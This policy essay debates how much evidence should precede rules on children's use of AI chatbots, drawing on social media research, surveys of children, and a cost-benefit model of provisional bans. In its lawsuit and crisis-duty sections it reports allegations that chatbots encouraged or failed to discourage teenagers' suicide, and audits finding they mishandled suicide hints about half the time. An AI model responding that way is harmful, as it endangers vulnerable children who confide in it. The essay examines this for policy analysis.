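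Children's privacy is a harder problem, since some children tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. But an evaluator can test a session limit without reading their conversations. Measuring the main outcome requires only a letter marking each account's study group, the user's rough age and the number of minutes used per day. Lubin and colleagues propose keeping individual records on the company's systems, where researchers could check them, and releasing only totals. The law should also ban companies from using data collected for the study to train models or sell advertising, and set a date for deleting it.

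Linking a child's chatbot use to school or health records is more intrusive, and few families agree to it. Of the 3,036 families that eSafety could ask, 443 completed the steps for linking test scores and 283 completed them for health records. A group of 283 children is far too small to show whether a rule reduced hospital treatment for self-harm. A regulator that wants to measure this should consider introducing the rule in different regions at different times, so that evaluators can compare total hospital admissions across regions without linking any child's records.

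## Should chatbot rules wait for better evidence?

Some chatbot rules need much more evidence than others. A duty to help a child who talks about suicide is a small burden and might save a life, so legislators have good reason to impose it now. A ban on chatbots for minors could take homework help and comfort away from millions of children, so it needs a study and an expiry date. People debating these rules in public mostly overlook this difference and argue only about whether to act or wait.

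### Act, hold back or act provisionally

Haidt and Rausch (2026), two researchers at New York University, make the best-known case for acting now in *Social media is harming adolescents*. They ask readers to judge social media by "the preponderance of the evidence", the standard in civil trials, where the plaintiff only has to be probably right. They argue that if social media turns out to be safe, a minimum age of 16 will mainly have made children wait for their accounts, but if it is dangerous, doing nothing will condemn millions of children to mental illness, self-harm and abuse.

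They extended this argument to AI companions in their 2025 introduction to McLean's essay *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*. They wrote that governments had let companies experiment on children with social media, and that "we must not make the same mistake again". Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes treating bans on AI companions as product recalls, so that companies would have to prove their chatbots safe before offering them again. In April 2026 Canada's Liberal party voted to limit how young people use social media and chatbots, though the vote isn't binding, according to The Globe and Mail's *Social Media Bans Are Wildly Popular. They Might Also Be a Mistake* (2026).

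Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wants governments to hold back, arguing that bans punish victims by "taking away the places they go to spend time with friends" (quoted by the UCI School of Social Ecology). Clark and Hetrick (2026) add in *Banning social media is a distraction from the real crisis* that most young people look online first when they need help with their mental health. They fear that a suicidal child would hide the problem from parents to avoid getting into trouble for using social media. Ambrose opposes banning minors from chatbots, as well as time limits and age checks for all users. On The Law Bytes Podcast (2026), Sara Grimes, who studies children's rights, criticised bans on both social media and chatbots as a moral panic.

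The third position is to act provisionally and use the law to produce the missing evidence. Luke Wolfenden, a public health researcher in Australia, called for "timely and coordinated evaluation" of social media restrictions in an opinion piece that BMJ Group published with the Australian study. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is the British science department's January review, which recommended experiments. An expiry date would be stricter than a review date, because the law would lapse unless its supporters persuaded the legislature to renew it.

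### Six more cases in 100

The first two camps both rely on the record of social media. Hardly anyone disputes that children encounter bullying and sexual approaches there. In an internal Instagram survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. People disagree about whether social media also makes children depressed or anxious, and by how much.

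Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, surveyed 1,195 Melbourne pupils every year. They compared pupils who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one hour, after adjusting for earlier mental health, bullying, sleep and other differences. A year later, the heavier users had 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 pupils (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). The gap was largest among girls aged 12 and 13, at 10.8 cases per 100 (2.7 to 18.9), but that interval is so wide that the true effect may be no larger for them than for other pupils.

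Clark and Hetrick, writing before this study came out, pointed to earlier research in which social media use accounted for less than 1% of the variation in depressive symptoms. The two findings sound contradictory but are compatible. The Melbourne figures imply that roughly 22% of the lighter users and 28% of the heavier ones had high symptoms. If the two groups were the same size, that gap would account for

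0.063² × 0.25 / (0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.5%

of the variation in who had them. So the two camps are partly arguing about how to describe an effect of similar size. Six cases per 100 is small next to everything else that makes teenagers unhappy, and large if it applies to most teenagers in a country.

It may also not be an effect of social media. Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy pupils may turn to social media, or that something else may cause both. The pupils reported their own use, and those data end in 2021.

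Even if the effect is real, a ban might not prevent it. Suppose half of girls aged 12 and 13 use social media for more than two hours a day. If a law got all of them below one hour, it would prevent about 5.4 cases per 100 girls. If it got only one in ten of them below one hour, it would prevent about 0.5. Dods Political Intelligence's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* makes the same point about the British debate, where people often treat evidence of harm as evidence that a ban would help.

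The Melbourne study also grouped pupils who never used social media with those who used it a little, so it can't show whether no use is better than a little. Young people who use social media for less than an hour a day report higher wellbeing than those who don't use it, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026). Non-users may differ from light users in other ways, but the finding supports limiting use more than banning it.

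Experiments could settle more of this, but Odgers and two colleagues reviewed experiments that restricted social media and found none that included anyone under 16. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* (2026), the lawyer Paloma Llaneza objects that the reviewers treat these experiments as too weak to support bans, yet use them to argue that the benefits are small. She also notes that Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee. Another commentator there, Josep Maria Suelves, points out that most of the reviewed experiments found benefits.

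Clark and Hetrick are open to a similar objection. They don't accept studies as proof that social media does harm if those studies can't show cause and effect. But they cite Australian parents' reports of lost friendships as a warning about the ban, and those reports can't show cause and effect either. Anyone who demands a controlled study of the harm should also demand one of the restriction.

None of these figures applies to chatbots, because the risks differ. A private chatbot doesn't show children classmates' photos to envy or let strangers message them, but it does reply to a child who says she wants to die, which social media doesn't do.

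### What the lawsuits can establish

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, joining Florida, which had sued in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old. The courts have yet to test these allegations.

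In an earlier case, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. According to McLean, the Setzer family's lawsuit says his mental health declined sharply after he began using Character.AI. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of its characters. He had also been diagnosed with anxiety and had recently been in trouble at school, and there was a gun in the home.

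The logs in such a case can show what the chatbot told the child and whether it offered help. Company documents can show what staff knew about the risk. This evidence could be enough to hold a company liable. But it is very hard to know whether a particular child would have lived without the chatbot, and no single case can show how often such deaths happen.

Adding up the cases doesn't solve this, because so many teenagers use chatbots. A Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) puts the share at 64% in the US, which has roughly 21 million residents aged 13 to 17. If 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year and chatbots have no effect at all, the number of users who die will still be about

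21,000,000 × 0.64 × 10 / 100,000 ≈ 1,300

a year. Some of them will have told a chatbot how they felt. The number of lawsuits can't reveal whether the true figure is above or below 1,300. Families who never see the conversations won't sue, and neither will the families of children whom a chatbot talked out of it.

The lawsuits are good evidence that chatbots can fail children whose lives are in danger, but we can't reliably estimate from them how many deaths a ban would prevent.

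### What children say

The research network EU Kids Online surveyed 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 countries, according to LSE's *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media*. 33% said age limits on social media would make them feel safer. About 45% said limits would restrict their freedom and rights, and 48% worried about staying in touch with friends, according to the Lisbon Council's *Children's views on restrictions on social media*.

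Slightly older people are more supportive. In a British survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 55% of people aged 16 to 24 said life would be better if under-16s were banned from social media. They have hindsight, but the ban wouldn't restrict them.

Public support for restrictions isn't enough to justify them, because children have rights that a majority can't override. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) says legislators must consider children's protection from harm alongside their rights to information, expression, privacy and a say in decisions that affect them. A government should therefore choose the less restrictive of two rules that protect children equally well. It should also ask children about chatbots before restricting their use, since these surveys were about social media. It should take particular care to include poorer children, who were more likely than others in the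 European survey to look online for information about mental health.

### How much evidence is enough?

Haidt and Rausch's argument about the two kinds of error can be written as a formula. A rule is worth adopting if

p × s × H > C,

where p is the probability that the harm is real, H is its size, s is the share of it that the rule would prevent, and C is the cost of the rule. If the harm would be ten times as large as the cost and the rule would prevent all of it, a probability of just over 10% is enough. That is a much lower bar than the "probably" that Haidt and Rausch ask for. But if the rule would prevent only a tenth of the harm, even certainty that the harm is real would do no more than break even.

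The formula leaves out what legislators could learn by waiting. Suppose a ban does 4 points of harm a year because users lose help and privacy. There is a 50% chance that it prevents 10 points of harm a year, and otherwise it prevents none. A one-year study would show which is true.

| Choice | Year 1 | Each later year | Average total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the ban for good | 1 | 1 | 5 |
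| Run the study first, then ban only if it works | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Ban and study together, then keep or repeal | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Acting provisionally scores highest here, but only if the government repeals a ban that fails. South Korea kept its gaming curfew for ten years, although the curfew's small effect on internet use had disappeared within about three. If the government never repealed a failed ban, acting provisionally would score 5, and running the study first would be far better. The ranking also depends on how confident legislators already are that the ban works. If they put the chance at 90%, passing it permanently would score 25 and waiting would score 21.6.

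The effects of waiting can also be hard to undo. After Babel's *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* argues that governments have only a brief window to shape a new technology before it becomes entrenched. That is a fair reason not to wait many years, but it probably applies less to companion chatbots than to social media, because a child can give up a chatbot without losing touch with friends.

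These considerations lead to different answers for different rules:

| Harm without the rule | Cost of the rule | Easy to undo? | Could a study change the decision? | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | Low | Yes | Probably not | Act now and keep testing |
| Possibly grave | High | Yes | Yes | Act provisionally, with an expiry date |
| Possibly grave | High | No | Yes | Study first |
| Small | High | Either | Probably not | Don't adopt it |

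### A crisis duty now, a ban on trial

A duty to respond when a child talks about suicide belongs in the first row. The possible harm is death, and audits have already found that chatbots mishandled hints of suicide about half the time. Even Ambrose, who opposes most restrictions, wants policymakers to address these conversations.

The details still need testing, because the harm from a false alarm depends on how the chatbot has to respond. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis, and the software detects 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 real crises and 999 false ones. Offering a helpline in those 999 cases would be a minor nuisance, but notifying parents would frighten 999 families, and children who learn that the chatbot reports them may stop confiding in it. California's new law lets companies choose between the two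 responses. Regulators could require the helpline immediately and run a trial of parental notification before making it compulsory.

A ban on use by minors belongs in the second row or the third. Companion chatbots may do grave harm to some children, but nobody seems to have run a trial in adolescents that shows their average effect. The drawbacks of a ban could be serious. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that companions help young users work through their emotions, and that a ban would force adults to prove their age. The evidence for those benefits in adolescents is as thin as the evidence of harm, so a study could change the decision in either direction.

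How easily a government could reverse the ban determines whether it belongs in the second row or the third. A company can reopen accounts in a day, but repeal may take years, and children who have moved to an unregulated app may not come back. An expiry date would end the ban unless lawmakers renewed it, but it would also give companies a reason to make the study fail, since an inconclusive result would free them from the ban. The law should therefore extend the ban automatically if a company withholds data.

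The recall Brookings proposes would shift the burden of proof to companies by keeping AI companions away from children until they were shown to be safe. It would be a permanent ban unless the law defined what counts as proof, such as a trial with a set number of consenting families and a limit on how much loneliness or dependence may rise.

Legislators can also split a ban into parts and decide how much evidence each part needs. They can immediately ban chatbots from sexual role-play with a 13-year-old, because that takes away nothing she needs for school or support. Stopping her from talking to a chatbot about her parents' divorce might leave her with nobody to confide in, so that part should wait for the results of a trial.
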